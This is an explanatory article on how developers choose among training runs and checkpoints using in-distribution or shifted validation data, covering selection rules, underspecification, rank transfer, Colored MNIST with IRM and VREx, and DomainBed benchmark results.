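# Choosing among training runs with in-distribution or shifted validation data

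## What a validation set can and cannot decide

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit a collection of labelled examples, and each execution of the procedure is a training run. Two runs on the same examples rarely produce the same model, because the procedure randomly chooses the initial weights, the order of the examples and often small changes to the examples. A single number, the random seed, determines all these choices. Developers also try different settings, such as the size of each adjustment, and save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during a run. They may end up with dozens of candidate models, but they normally deploy only one.

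Developers usually choose among training runs by setting aside some labelled examples before training, scoring each candidate model on this validation set, and keeping the one with the best score. The validation examples normally come from the same source as the training examples, which makes them in-distribution (ID) data. A good score on them is evidence that the model will do well on more data of the same kind. Many models are later used on different data. For example, a classifier trained on one hospital's scans may be used at another hospital with different scanners and patients, where its inputs are shifted, or out-of-distribution (OOD), data. Whether the candidate with the best ID score is also the best on OOD data varies a good deal from case to case and has to be tested. Researchers face the same problem when they compare two training methods, because they have to pick a run of each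 and the comparison depends partly on how they pick.

### Selection rules and their assumptions

A selection rule is the procedure for picking one run or checkpoint from several, including the data it uses. Much of the argument about such rules comes from domain generalization, a field in which researchers train a model on several domains and hope it will work on a new one. A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital or one style of picture. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) complained that some papers in this field did not explain how they had chosen their settings, so readers could not rule out that the test data had guided the choice. They argued that choosing settings is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, and that it requires an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data.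 They described three rules and the assumption behind each.

Under training-domain validation, the developer splits each training domain into a large part for training and a small part for validation, pools the small parts, and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on the pool. This assumes that training and test examples follow similar distributions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cite a 2010 theorem by Ben-David and colleagues, which bounds a classifier's error in the test domain by its error in the training domain plus a measure of the distance between the domains. The bound is informative when that distance is small, but when it is large, almost any ranking of the candidate models in the test domain is consistent with the bound.

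Leave-one-domain-out validation simulates the arrival of a new domain. With four training hospitals, the developer trains four models for each group of settings, leaving out a different hospital each time, then tests each model on the hospital left out and averages the four accuracies. The developer then uses the settings with the best average to train a final model on all four hospitals. The method assumes that training and test domains are drawn from a common population and that the goal is good average performance over that population. Two hospitals from the same regional chain would be poor evidence about a clinic abroad. The method also takes a lot of compute, because each group of settings requires a training run for every hospital. It ranks settings, not individual runs, so the final model has not been tested on a held-out domain, and the method offers little help in choosing among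 candidates that differ only in their seeds.

Oracle selection keeps the model with the best score on a validation set from the test domain. It assumes access to that domain, which a developer seldom has before deployment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept it as a valid way to benchmark methods, though they use it to study methods that come without a selection rule. They allow each method only twenty evaluations on the test domain, one for each combination of settings, made at the last checkpoint of the run. Without a limit, a researcher could train on the test domain. With the limit, oracle results can be too high because selection uses the test distribution, or too low because it uses so few evaluations.

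A fourth rule uses a validation set that matches neither the training domains nor the test domain. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) chose some of their models this way in *OoD-Bench*, assuming that a model that does well on one shift will do well on another. Other rules use only training-domain data but change the score. For example, *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) ranks the checkpoints that clear an accuracy threshold by the quality of their predicted probabilities. However, a formal proof shows that no rule limited to training-domain data works in every case. Even on standard photo benchmarks, the choice of rule can change how methods compare.

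### Ties

Suppose that ten runs all score about 91% on the validation set. The ID data then give no useful ranking, but the ten models may still behave differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models with equivalent held-out scores on ID data, even though the type of model and the training data stay the same. The equation x + y = 10 is similarly underspecified because it has infinitely many solutions and gives no basis for preferring one. A pipeline that responds only to ID performance chooses arbitrarily among the equivalent models, so it may miss one that would behave well in the new setting.

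Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. The standard SIR model tracks how many people in a population of size N are susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered, by two main equations:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D

Here β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is still susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation reduces to dI/dt = (β − 1/D)·I. Infections then grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. A forecaster who fits the model to early case counts therefore learns only this difference, not β or D separately.

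An epidemic model with a transmission rate of β = 0.7 per day and an infectious period of D = 2 days has an early growth rate of 0.7 − 1/2 = 0.2 per day. With β = 0.25 and D = 20, the growth rate is 0.25 − 1/20, also 0.2 per day. Infections double about every three and a half days in both versions, so held-out counts from the same early weeks cannot distinguish them.

The later course of the two epidemics is very different. Dividing the second equation by the first gives dI/dS = −1 + N/(R·S), where R = βD is the number of people whom one case infects at the outset. Infections peak when the susceptible share has fallen to 1/R, and integrating from a population that starts almost wholly susceptible gives the infected share at that moment:

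peak share = 1 − (1 + ln R)/R

The first pair gives an R of 1.4, with about 4.5% of the population ill at the peak, and the second gives an R of 5, with 48% ill. Anyone planning hospital beds needs to know which forecast to believe, but they can't use the validation score to decide because it is the same for both.

If studies of patients show that people stay infectious for about two days, then β has to be 0.7 and the lower peak follows. Collecting the early counts more carefully would not settle these values. D'Amour and colleagues note that epidemiologists who advise governments do use such outside evidence, on the course of infection for D and on patterns of contact for β. In the paper's simulation, the pair of values that the fitting procedure returned depended on its starting value of D, which has nothing to do with the disease.

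Neural networks have a great many adjustable numbers, and different training runs often perform about equally well. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images differed by 1.4 points between the best and worst runs. Jordan then split the test images into two halves and found that the top quarter of runs on the first half did only 0.02 points better than average on the second. Nearly all the variation came from which images the test set happened to contain, so a developer would gain little by picking the highest-scoring run. Jordan estimated that the runs' true accuracy, meaning their accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images, had a standard deviation of about 0.03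 points.

The same held for 1,000 runs on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, where the estimate was 0.034 points. On sketches of the same classes it was 0.257 points, more than seven times as large, so runs that were almost interchangeable on photographs were measurably less so on sketches. Jordan also found a case where runs were not tied in distribution. Repeated fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) of the language model BERT-Large gave true accuracies with a standard deviation of about two points, so there were real differences for ordinary validation to detect.

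Two models can remain tied on ID error even as data accumulate. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simple network whose first layer keeps its random initial weights while training fits only the second. As the numbers of examples and neurons grow without limit in a fixed proportion, any two such networks become indistinguishable by ID error. Yet a small shift of the inputs, tailored to one network, can triple its error and leave the other's almost unchanged. Because an adversary chooses the shift, the result doesn't show how often such differences would appear in ordinary deployment.

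### Conflicts

If two runs tie on in-distribution (ID) validation data, the developer has no basis for choosing between them, and in a conflict, the run with the higher ID score is the worse one in deployment. D'Amour and colleagues call such a conflict a structural failure. One of their examples is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink surgeons use to mark suspicious lesions. The ink records a doctor's judgement, which may draw on information missing from the photograph, so the most accurate possible model on that data has to use it. But a classifier meant to help with diagnosis will be used on lesions that no one has marked yet.

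The counts in one dataset that Ye and colleagues assembled show how the selection rules fare in such a case. The task is to tell animals from vehicles in photographs taken on snow, in forests, on beaches and on grass. In the two training domains, nearly all the animals appear in forests or on grass and nearly all the vehicles on snow or beaches. The test domain largely reverses this pairing. One hypothetical model ignores the object and answers from the background. Another recognizes the object and is right 90% of the time whatever the background.

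| Data used for the choice | Background model | Object model |
|---|---|---|
| Training domains, pooled | 96% | 90% |
| Each training domain in turn, held out | 96% on average | 90% |
| Separate validation set with balanced backgrounds | 50% | 90% |
| Test domain | 10% | 90% |

The models are hypothetical, and the background model's percentages follow from the number of photographs in each group. Training-domain validation selects the background model, and so does leave-one-domain-out validation, because both training domains contain the same misleading pattern and holding one out does not remove it. The balanced set selects the right model because it removes the correlation between background and object, even though it does not resemble the test domain, where the pattern is reversed. Ye and colleagues likewise distrust training-domain validation on this sort of data because, under a spurious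 correlation, very high accuracy in the training domains often goes with low accuracy in new ones.

Retraining with only the seed changed can help to tell the two failures apart. In a conflict, one would expect every run to show the same defect, since it improves performance on the training data each time, whereas in a tie only some runs have it. Extra evidence can break a tie without lowering ID accuracy, because the better run is already one of those tied. In a conflict, the developer must accept a lower ID score or change the training data so that the misleading feature no longer improves performance. Real cases can mix the two, and a developer who has trained only one model cannot tell which problem it has.

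### Rank transfer and the gain from choosing

A shift can make a task much harder without harming model selection. If every candidate's score drops by twenty points, the best one before the shift is still the best one after it. Selection depends on whether the candidates keep their order. Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, measure this as rank transfer, the Spearman rank correlation between the candidates' validation losses and their losses in deployment. It is 1 when the two rankings are identical, near 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

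Pools of 48 small networks were trained with different settings on biological prediction tasks. Rank transfer was between 0.44 and 0.77 for predicting properties of molecules, even on splits designed to separate training molecules from test molecules. It was 0.19 for predicting how cells respond to unfamiliar drugs, and 0.01 and −0.10 on two protein tasks. In the second protein task, every variant in the deployment data was fitter than the fittest one in training, so the networks had to extrapolate. The best network on that task was typically four times as wide as the one selected using validation data, and had about twice the learning rate. Validation data from the training range could not have shown that these different settings were needed.

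Measurements of rank transfer can mislead when the pool of networks is small or includes degenerate ones. On the other protein task, the figure was −0.75 before Nagarsekar and colleagues removed degenerate networks from the pool. These had collapsed to nearly constant outputs, which scored badly in validation but well in deployment, where hardly any working network could beat a constant guess. *A discrete generative model of neuronal spiking activity on microelectrode arrays* (2026) reports four runs with validation scores between 0.2123 and 0.2138. The run that the developers shipped came second in validation and last in deployment. However, the run that came first in validation also came first in deployment, and four runs are far too few to estimate a correlation.

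How much a developer stands to gain from choosing well depends on more than this correlation. Suppose that validation and deployment scores across runs follow a joint normal distribution, and that the developer trains K independent runs and deploys the one with the best validation score. Compared with deploying a run at random, the expected gain is

ρ · σ · m(K)

where ρ is the correlation between validation and deployment scores, σ is the standard deviation of deployment scores between runs, and m(K) is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. The reasoning is short. A run whose validation score lies z standard deviations above the mean has an expected deployment score of ρσz above the mean, and for the best of K runs the average value of z is m(K). Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, prove the formula for software agents that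 choose among candidate programs, and point out that animal and plant breeders have long used the same equation to predict the response to selection.

If deployment accuracy is normally distributed across independent runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten runs is expected to be about 1.54 standard deviations, or 4.6 points, above the mean. For a hundred runs, the expected gap is about 2.51 standard deviations, or 7.5 points.

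| Correlation ρ | Chance that the better-validated of two runs deploys better | Expected gain, 10 runs | Expected gain, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 4.6 points | 7.5 points |
| 0.6 | 70% | 2.8 points | 4.5 points |
| 0.1 | 53% | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
| −0.3 | 40% | −1.4 points | −2.3 points |

At a correlation of 0.1, which is close to a tie, training ten times as many runs adds about a third of a point. Keeping the original ten runs but switching to validation data with a correlation of 0.6 adds more than two points. Lee and colleagues report that a judge with a correlation of 0.35 needs 907 candidates to match the result that a judge with a correlation of 0.80 gets from eight. In the last row of the table, which is a conflict, a longer search makes the outcome worse.

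The formula is an idealization, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, real scores are not exactly normal, and checkpoints from a single run are not independent. σ is the true spread, whereas the spread in a table of test scores also includes sampling noise. With Jordan's estimates of the true spread, even a perfect choice among ten ImageNet runs would gain only about 0.05 points on photographs and about 0.4 on sketches.

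*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) reports the same gap in language models between how much checkpoints differ and how much is gained by choosing among them. Within a fine-tuning run, the best checkpoint typically beat the worst by 3.5 points. Across 60 runs on mathematical problems, choosing the checkpoint with the best accuracy on about 300 validation examples gained 0.01 points over keeping the last one, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to 0.35. Choosing by validation loss, a measure of how much probability the model gives to the reference answers, lost 0.7 points. A wide spread between checkpoints therefore does not prove that a selection rule can gain from it. The result does not make validation worthless, however, because the last checkpoint is probably harder to beat than the random pick in the formula. Larger validation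 sets also improved the choice, by about 0.3 points between 32 examples and the full set.

### Stress tests

When training runs tie on average in-distribution (ID) score, a developer needs other evidence to choose between them. This evidence often comes from stress tests, which check a specific behaviour that the ID score does not. D'Amour and colleagues first state explicitly how the model should behave, so that a test can show when it doesn't. They distinguish three kinds of stress test.

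A stratified test divides an ordinary test set by some feature and compares the model's performance across the groups. Buolamwini and Gebru did this in 2018 for face-analysis software, with skin type as the feature. Such a test can use in-distribution data that the developer already has, if someone has recorded the feature, and it can distinguish two runs with the same average performance. However, its estimates are imprecise for small groups. In a group of 100 people, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 3 points, which may be larger than the difference between the runs.

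A shifted test measures average performance on a distribution that differs from the training data in a chosen way. ImageNet-C, for instance, consists of ImageNet photographs with added noise and other corruptions. A developer can also collect new data with a different instrument or from a different place.

A contrastive test makes a controlled change to a single input and checks whether the output responds as it should. For example, a model that classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable should give the same verdict when "he" is changed to "she" in a review. A model may have the same average accuracy on the original and altered reviews and still reverse its verdict on many of them, because new errors replace old ones. These reversals show up only when each review is compared with its altered version.

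A model can fail any of these tests in a way that matters to its users, but that alone does not make the test useful for choosing between runs. The gain formula applies with the stress score in place of the validation score, so a test on noisy photographs improves the choice only to the extent that the runs that perform best on them also perform best in deployment.

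## Coloured digits: an improvement that depends on seeing the test domain

Colored MNIST is a small image task in which the most accurate model on the training domains fails badly on the test domain. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) designed it that way in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They set every probability in the task, so one can calculate what each kind of model should score. Two training methods beat ordinary training on it by about ten points on average, but only when researchers use data from the test domain to choose among the training runs.

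### How the task works

MNIST is a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues turn it into a two-class problem with coloured digits. They give each image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, then flip it with a probability of 25% to get the final label that the model has to predict. They colour the digit red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but deliberately swap the colours for 20% of the images in the first training domain, 10% in the second and 90% in the test domain.

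The colour depends on the final label, so it carries information about the flips that the digit's shape does not. A model that uses only the shape can be right at most 75% of the time in any domain, while the accuracy of a model that uses only the colour depends on the domain.

| Model answers from | First training domain | Second training domain | Both pooled | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
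| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |

A network can use both shape and colour, but the choice between them matters only on images where they disagree. In the pooled training data, colour is right and shape is wrong on 0.85 × 0.25, or about 21%, of the images. Shape is right and colour is wrong on 0.15 × 0.75, or about 11%. The best policy is therefore to follow colour every time, and a model that also uses shape still cannot do better than 85%. Collecting more images from the same two domains would not change this. In the test domain, shape is right and colour is wrong on 67.5% of the images, and the reverse holds on 2.5%.

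Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average error on the pooled training data. Over ten runs, Arjovsky and colleagues' ERM networks averaged 87.4% accuracy on the training domains and 17.1% on the test domain. The training accuracy is above 85% probably because the networks memorized some of the flipped labels. Networks that saw only greyscale versions of the images reached 73.0% on the test domain, so the shape is not hard to learn once the colour is gone.

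### Two methods that look for a stable feature

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in the same paper, uses differences between the two training domains. A digit from 5 to 9 has label 1 with 75% probability in both domains, but a red digit has label 1 with 80% probability in one and 90% in the other. A model that relies on colour therefore cannot have the right confidence in both. If it predicts the pooled figure of 85% for red digits, it is overconfident in the first domain and underconfident in the second.

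IRM turns this mismatch into a penalty. Let R_e(f) be the average loss of model f in domain e, and multiply the model's output by a number w. If the confidence is right for that domain, moving w slightly away from 1 does not reduce the loss, so the slope of the loss at w = 1 is zero. The practical version of IRM minimizes

Σ_e [ R_e(f) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·f) at w = 1)² ]

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. With λ = 0 this is ERM.

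Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed a simpler penalty. Their method, VREx, adds the variance of the losses across the training domains:

Σ_e R_e(f) + β · Var(R_1, …, R_m)

Error rates can stand in for the losses to illustrate this. The colour model has errors of 0.20 and 0.10, which sum to 0.30 and have a variance of 0.0025. The shape model has an error of 0.25 in both domains, so its sum is 0.50 and its variance is zero. The shape model has the lower objective when β is greater than 0.20/0.0025, or 80. To reach the shape model, the network has to make more mistakes in both training domains, which Krueger and colleagues acknowledge is counter-intuitive.

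In the original experiments the penalties seemed to work. IRM reached 66.9% accuracy on the test domain and VREx 68.7%, close to the greyscale networks. But on the training domains they scored about 71%, roughly 16 points below ERM. A developer without any images from the test domain would see only this drop in accuracy and would have good reason to discard the IRM and VREx models. Krueger and colleagues state below their table that some of its results came from tuning on the test set.

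### The same runs under three selection rules

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz included Colored MNIST in DomainBed, their software for comparing domain generalization methods under identical conditions. For each method, they trained networks with twenty random combinations of settings and applied each selection rule to the same twenty runs. They repeated the whole procedure three times. They tested on each of the three domains in turn and trained on the other two. The table gives accuracy on each test domain, which is named by how often colour agrees with the label.

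| Selection rule | Method | Test on 90% domain | Test on 80% domain | Test on reversed (10%) domain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | ERM | 71.7 | 72.9 | 10.0 | 51.5 |
| | IRM | 72.5 | 73.3 | 10.2 | 52.0 |
| | VREx | 72.4 | 72.9 | 10.2 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | ERM | 50.0 | 50.1 | 10.0 | 36.7 |
| | IRM | 46.7 | 51.2 | 23.1 | 40.3 |
| | VREx | 50.2 | 50.5 | 10.1 | 36.9 |
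| Oracle | ERM | 71.8 | 72.9 | 28.7 | 57.8 |
| | IRM | 72.0 | 72.5 | 58.5 | 67.7 |
| | VREx | 72.8 | 73.0 | 55.2 | 67.0 |

ERM's average of 51.5% is close to chance, but it combines two cases in which ERM does nearly as well as possible with a third in which it fails almost completely. In the two easy cases, the training data includes the reversed domain. Pooling it with the 80% domain lowers the agreement between colour and label to 45%, and pooling it with the 90% domain lowers it to 50%. Colour is then almost useless for predicting the label, so the model learns to use shape through ordinary training, without any penalty.

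All of the advantage of IRM and VREx under oracle selection comes from the reversed domain. IRM beats ERM there by 29.8 points, which becomes 9.9 points after averaging over three domains. A method can also have a higher average for reasons unrelated to the reversal. Adaptive risk minimization has the best average under training-domain validation, 56.2%, with scores of 82.0% and 76.5% on the two easy domains and 10.2% on the reversed one. Ye and colleagues avoid this problem by always testing on the reversed domain, since rotating the domains would destroy the split the task was built around.

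IRM scored 10.2% on the reversed domain under training-domain validation and 58.5% under oracle selection, from the same twenty runs. The range of settings helps explain the gap. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew λ and β at random between 0.1 and 100,000, so some runs were close to ERM and others had a very strong penalty. A run in which the penalty suppresses colour has validation accuracy about ten points lower on the training domains, so training-domain validation instead selects a run in which the penalty had little effect.

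### Why leave-one-domain-out validation does worst

Leave-one-domain-out validation scores each combination of settings on a domain that the network has not seen, but here it leaves each trial network only one domain to learn from, because one of the three is reserved for testing and another is held out for validation. Within a single domain, the reliability of colour does not vary. The VREx penalty is zero, since one number has no variance, and the IRM penalty can no longer reflect differences between the confidence that suits one domain and the confidence that suits another.

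When the 90% domain is the test domain, a network trained on the 80% domain alone learns to predict from colour and scores about 10% on the reversed domain. A network trained on the reversed domain alone learns the opposite association and scores about 20% on the 80% domain. Settings that let the network learn its task therefore average 15%, while settings that leave it almost untrained average 50%, which is chance. The selection rule picks the second kind, and retraining on both domains with those settings gives another network that has learned very little. This would explain why ERM scored 50.0% and 50.1% in the two cases where training-domain validation gave more than 70%.

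When the reversed domain is the test domain, colour models trained on either of the other two domains average 85% on the other one, so the rule selects colour models. The apparent exception is IRM, at 23.1% with a standard error of 10.7 points over three repetitions. Two results near 10% and one near 50% would produce about these figures, so the apparent gain may come from a single network that performed at chance.

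Three domains are an extreme case. With more training domains, each trial network would still be trained on several of them, so the penalties could compare domains.

### Do the penalties work?

These results could mean that IRM and VREx do not work, and that the original papers reported what tuning on the test domain can achieve. There is independent evidence for this. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) ran the original IRM code on a different set of coloured digits, with two colours per label. IRM never beat ERM in these experiments, although a greyscale baseline solved the task. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) made colour the stable feature instead of the digit, and found that this made the failures of the practical penalty easier to see.

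However, tuning on the test domain cannot fully explain the improvement. ERM was tuned the same way in DomainBed and still scored only 28.7% on the reversed domain, so the penalties produced networks that ordinary training did not.

It is less clear how good those networks are. They should be compared with chance rather than with ERM, because an overly strong penalty can produce a network that ignores the image, and such a network scores 50% on the reversed domain. Oracle selection would favour it over any colour model. In DomainBed, IRM scores 58.5% with a standard error of 3.3 points, and VREx scores 55.2% with a standard error of 4.0, so IRM is probably better than chance and VREx may not be. The original settings gave clearer results, with 66.9% for IRM and 68.7% for VREx. The penalties seem able to make a network use shape on this task, but only with some settings.

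These settings can be rare. Krueger and colleagues made variants of the task in which the training domains also differed in how common certain digits or colours were, and tried 340 random combinations of settings at each level of imbalance. In some of the harder variants, VREx beat chance with 2% to 24% of the combinations, while IRM beat chance with none.

### Could a rule find the good runs without test data?

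The other reading is that the methods work but lack a usable selection rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz come close to this view when they call a method without such a rule incomplete. In this task, a developer could prefer runs with equal accuracy in both training domains, because a colour model's accuracy differs by ten points between them while a shape model's stays the same. But random guessing is also equally accurate in every domain. The developer would therefore have to decide after training how much accuracy to give up for more equal results, which is the same decision as choosing β before training.

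Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, tried to answer that question from theory. They slightly changed the VREx penalty, derived a scheme for setting its weight, and report that the method finds a stable predictor under certain conditions. Any such scheme depends on an assumption stated by Krueger and colleagues, that the test domain will differ from the training domains in the same ways that the training domains differ from one another, though perhaps by more. Colored MNIST satisfies this assumption by design. If one hospital's labels were noisier than another's, equal accuracy would be the wrong goal. In simulations with this kind of difference in noise, Krueger and colleagues found that VREx did poorly while IRM succeeded.

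### A restricted look at the test domain

*WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of ten time-series datasets, offers a compromise for research. As under the oracle rule, only one checkpoint per training run can be evaluated on the test domain, but which checkpoint that is depends on the kind of data.

Three of the datasets from Gagnon-Audet and colleagues copy the design of Colored MNIST, with a misleading feature that agrees with the label 80%, 90% or 10% of the time, depending on the domain, and a stable one that agrees 75% of the time. For these they use the final checkpoint, as DomainBed does, because in-distribution accuracy can peak before the network learns to rely on the stable feature. A simple feature that is strongly correlated with the label lets a network reduce its training error quickly, so early in the run accuracy is very high in the training domains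 and very low in the test domain. If the penalty later moves the network towards the stable feature, its accuracy on the training domains falls. Selecting the checkpoint with the best in-distribution score will then tend to favour an early one, even in a run that ended well. Delaying the full penalty, as they do by up to 2,000 training steps, makes this more likely.

With training-domain validation, all nine methods tested scored between 9.2% and 10.4% on these datasets. When runs were chosen by evaluating each final checkpoint once on the test domain, IRM reached 58.8% and VREx 63.7% on a task with artificial signals, where ERM reached 12.1%. On two tasks with short videos of coloured digits, IRM and VREx scored between 49.7% and 52.7%, which is only about as good as guessing, and ERM scored about 30%.

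The final checkpoint is a poor choice for real data, because nobody knows in advance how long each run should last and many runs continue until the network overfits. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues therefore use oracle train-domain validation, which first chooses one checkpoint per run by its score on the training domains, then chooses among these checkpoints by their scores on the test domain. This rule would work badly for the coloured digits, because the first step could discard the late checkpoints that had stopped relying on colour.

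On five real datasets, including brain recordings, sign-language videos and readings from phones and watches, choosing runs with test-domain data did not bring IRM and VREx level with ordinary training (ERM). ERM averaged 66.4% with training-domain validation and 68.3% with test-domain validation. IRM rose from 62.6% to 63.2% and VREx from 59.6% to 60.6%, so both fell further behind ERM. A missing selection rule may explain much of their failure on coloured digits, but it doesn't explain why they trail ERM on these datasets.

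## Photo benchmarks: how the selection rule changes the ranking of methods

Colored MNIST contains an artificial conflict between training and test domains, but most work on domain generalization uses real pictures. On these datasets, the selection rule can change a method's score by more than the gap between methods, but it affects their ranking much less. A study that compares scores obtained under different rules can therefore report a gain that does not exist.

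### The DomainBed experiment

The final version of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison, published in 2021, covers 14 methods and seven datasets. Two of the datasets, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, consist of digits. Rotated MNIST has six domains, which differ in the angle of the digits. The other five datasets consist of pictures.

| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photos, art, cartoons, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
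| VLCS | Four collections of photographs | 10,729 | 5 |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product pictures, photos | 15,588 | 65 |
| Terra Incognita | Wildlife cameras at four locations | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | Six styles, from photos to quick drawings | 586,575 | 345 |

For each method and test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz applied every selection rule to the same 20 runs, as on Colored MNIST. They trained on 80% of each training domain and kept 20% for choosing among runs. For the oracle rule, they chose using 20% of the test domain. They measured final accuracy on the other 80%, so an oracle gain reflects knowledge of the domain and not of the particular test images. Each of the three repetitions used new settings, seeds and splits, so the standard errors include the effect of luck in the search. In all, they trained 58,000 models. On the picture datasets, every method started from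 ResNet-50, a network of about 23 million weights already trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

### Where data from the test domain helped

Ordinary training (ERM) averaged 66.6% under training-domain validation, 63.2% under leave-one-domain-out validation and 68.7% under oracle selection.

| Dataset | Training-domain | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle | Oracle minus training-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
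| Colored MNIST | 51.5 | 36.7 | 57.8 | +6.3 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.7 | 97.8 | −0.2 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 77.2 | 77.6 | +0.1 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 83.0 | 86.7 | +1.2 |
| Office-Home | 66.5 | 65.7 | 66.4 | −0.1 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 | 41.4 | 53.0 | +6.9 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 40.6 | 41.3 | +0.4 |
| Average | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 | +2.1 |

Terra Incognita and Colored MNIST account for about nine tenths of the oracle gain. There is almost none on VLCS and Office-Home, which could mean either that all the candidates were equally good or that training-domain validation already found good ones. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) supports the second explanation, though with a smaller network. Zaveri measured the test accuracy of 64 combinations of settings for each test domain in these two datasets. The best combination beat the median by 2.8 to 9.5 points, so the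 candidates did differ. The rank correlation between pooled validation accuracy and test accuracy averaged 0.81 on VLCS and 0.94 on Office-Home.

Leave-one-domain-out validation lowered ERM's average accuracy by 3.4 points compared with training-domain validation. More than half of that drop came from Colored MNIST, where this rule tends to select almost untrained networks. The average drop on the other six datasets was 1.5 points.

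### Small changes of order, large changes of level

CORAL had the highest average under all three rules. It makes the mean and covariance of a network's internal features similar across the training domains.

| Selection rule | ERM | CORAL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 66.6 | 67.5 | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.2 | 65.0 | 1.8 |
| Oracle | 68.7 | 69.2 | 0.5 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method improves on ERM by more than one point under any of the selection rules. Their table contradicts this for leave-one-domain-out validation, where CORAL beats ERM by 1.8 points. They report that none of the improvements over ERM was statistically significant with this number of trials.

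The ranking of the 14 methods by average score changes only moderately with the selection rule. The ranking under training-domain validation has a rank correlation of 0.88 with the ranking under leave-one-domain-out validation and 0.90 with the ranking under oracle selection. Rankings on single datasets can be much less stable. On Terra Incognita, ERM rises from ninth under training-domain validation to second under oracle selection, while IRM falls from joint fourth to last. Many methods in neighboring places on this dataset differ by less than a point, and ERM's standard error under training-domain validation is 1.8 points.

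The difference in accuracy between the selection rules matters more if a paper mixes them. With oracle selection, even the two weakest methods average 66.9%, above ERM's 66.6% with training-domain validation. Researchers who tuned their own method on the test domain and ERM on the training domains could therefore have reported an improvement over ERM for any of the other 13 methods. VREx would seem to beat ERM by 1.6 points, although ERM leads it by 1.0 point when both use training-domain validation and by 0.5 points when both use the oracle.

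### How much of the earlier gains came from selection

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared their ERM results with the best published results on Rotated MNIST, VLCS, PACS and Office-Home. ERM averaged 81.9% with training-domain validation, while the best competitor on each dataset averaged 81.6%. Undisclosed tuning on test data could have inflated the gains reported over the previous decade, but this comparison doesn't show that it did, because the new ERM baseline was also stronger in other ways.

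One difference was that some earlier papers used ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50. Moving to the larger network raised ERM's average by 3.7 points. Data augmentation, which randomly crops, flips and recolours the training images, added 0.5. Both averages include the two datasets of digits, which these changes did not affect. With augmentation, the larger network added 4.9 points on VLCS, PACS and Office-Home, and oracle selection added only 0.4.

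RSC repeatedly suppresses the features that a network relies on most. Its original paper reported 87.8% on PACS with ResNet-50, which DomainBed also uses, so the results are easier to compare. In DomainBed, RSC reached 85.2% with training-domain validation and 86.2% with the oracle, so limited access to the test domain recovered 1.0 of the missing 2.6 points. Less restricted tuning might recover more, but so might a better implementation.

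Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that their negative result does not refute earlier work, since competing methods might beat ERM with stronger implementations. They add that a claim of the form "method X does not outperform ERM" can be checked only for a specific experimental setting. Many methods could match ERM because one of their hyperparameters can switch off the extra penalty. They also doubt that these are the right datasets, because someone who wanted to classify cartoons would do best to collect and label a few, and it is unclear why a network trained on photographs should manage without them.

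### Choosing checkpoints on the test set

DomainBed's oracle selection uses only the last checkpoint of each run. Some researchers still score every checkpoint on the test set, which gives them many more chances to find a favourable one. In *What Does LOL Measure?*, Srinivasan (2026) examined benchmarks for brightening low-light photographs and found that the public training configurations of three leading methods select checkpoints using the test images.

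To measure the effect, Srinivasan trained a small network from scratch five times, held out 50 training pairs for validation, and scored a checkpoint every 1,000 steps up to 20,000. The score was the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures in decibels (dB) how closely the output matches a well-lit reference photograph. In the three runs on the LOL-v1 dataset, the checkpoint with the best test score beat the one with the best validation score by 0.08 to 0.16 dB. In the two runs on LOLv2-Real, the advantage was 0.92 and 2.03 dB. For a single image, a gain of 2.03 dB means a 37% lower mean squared error.

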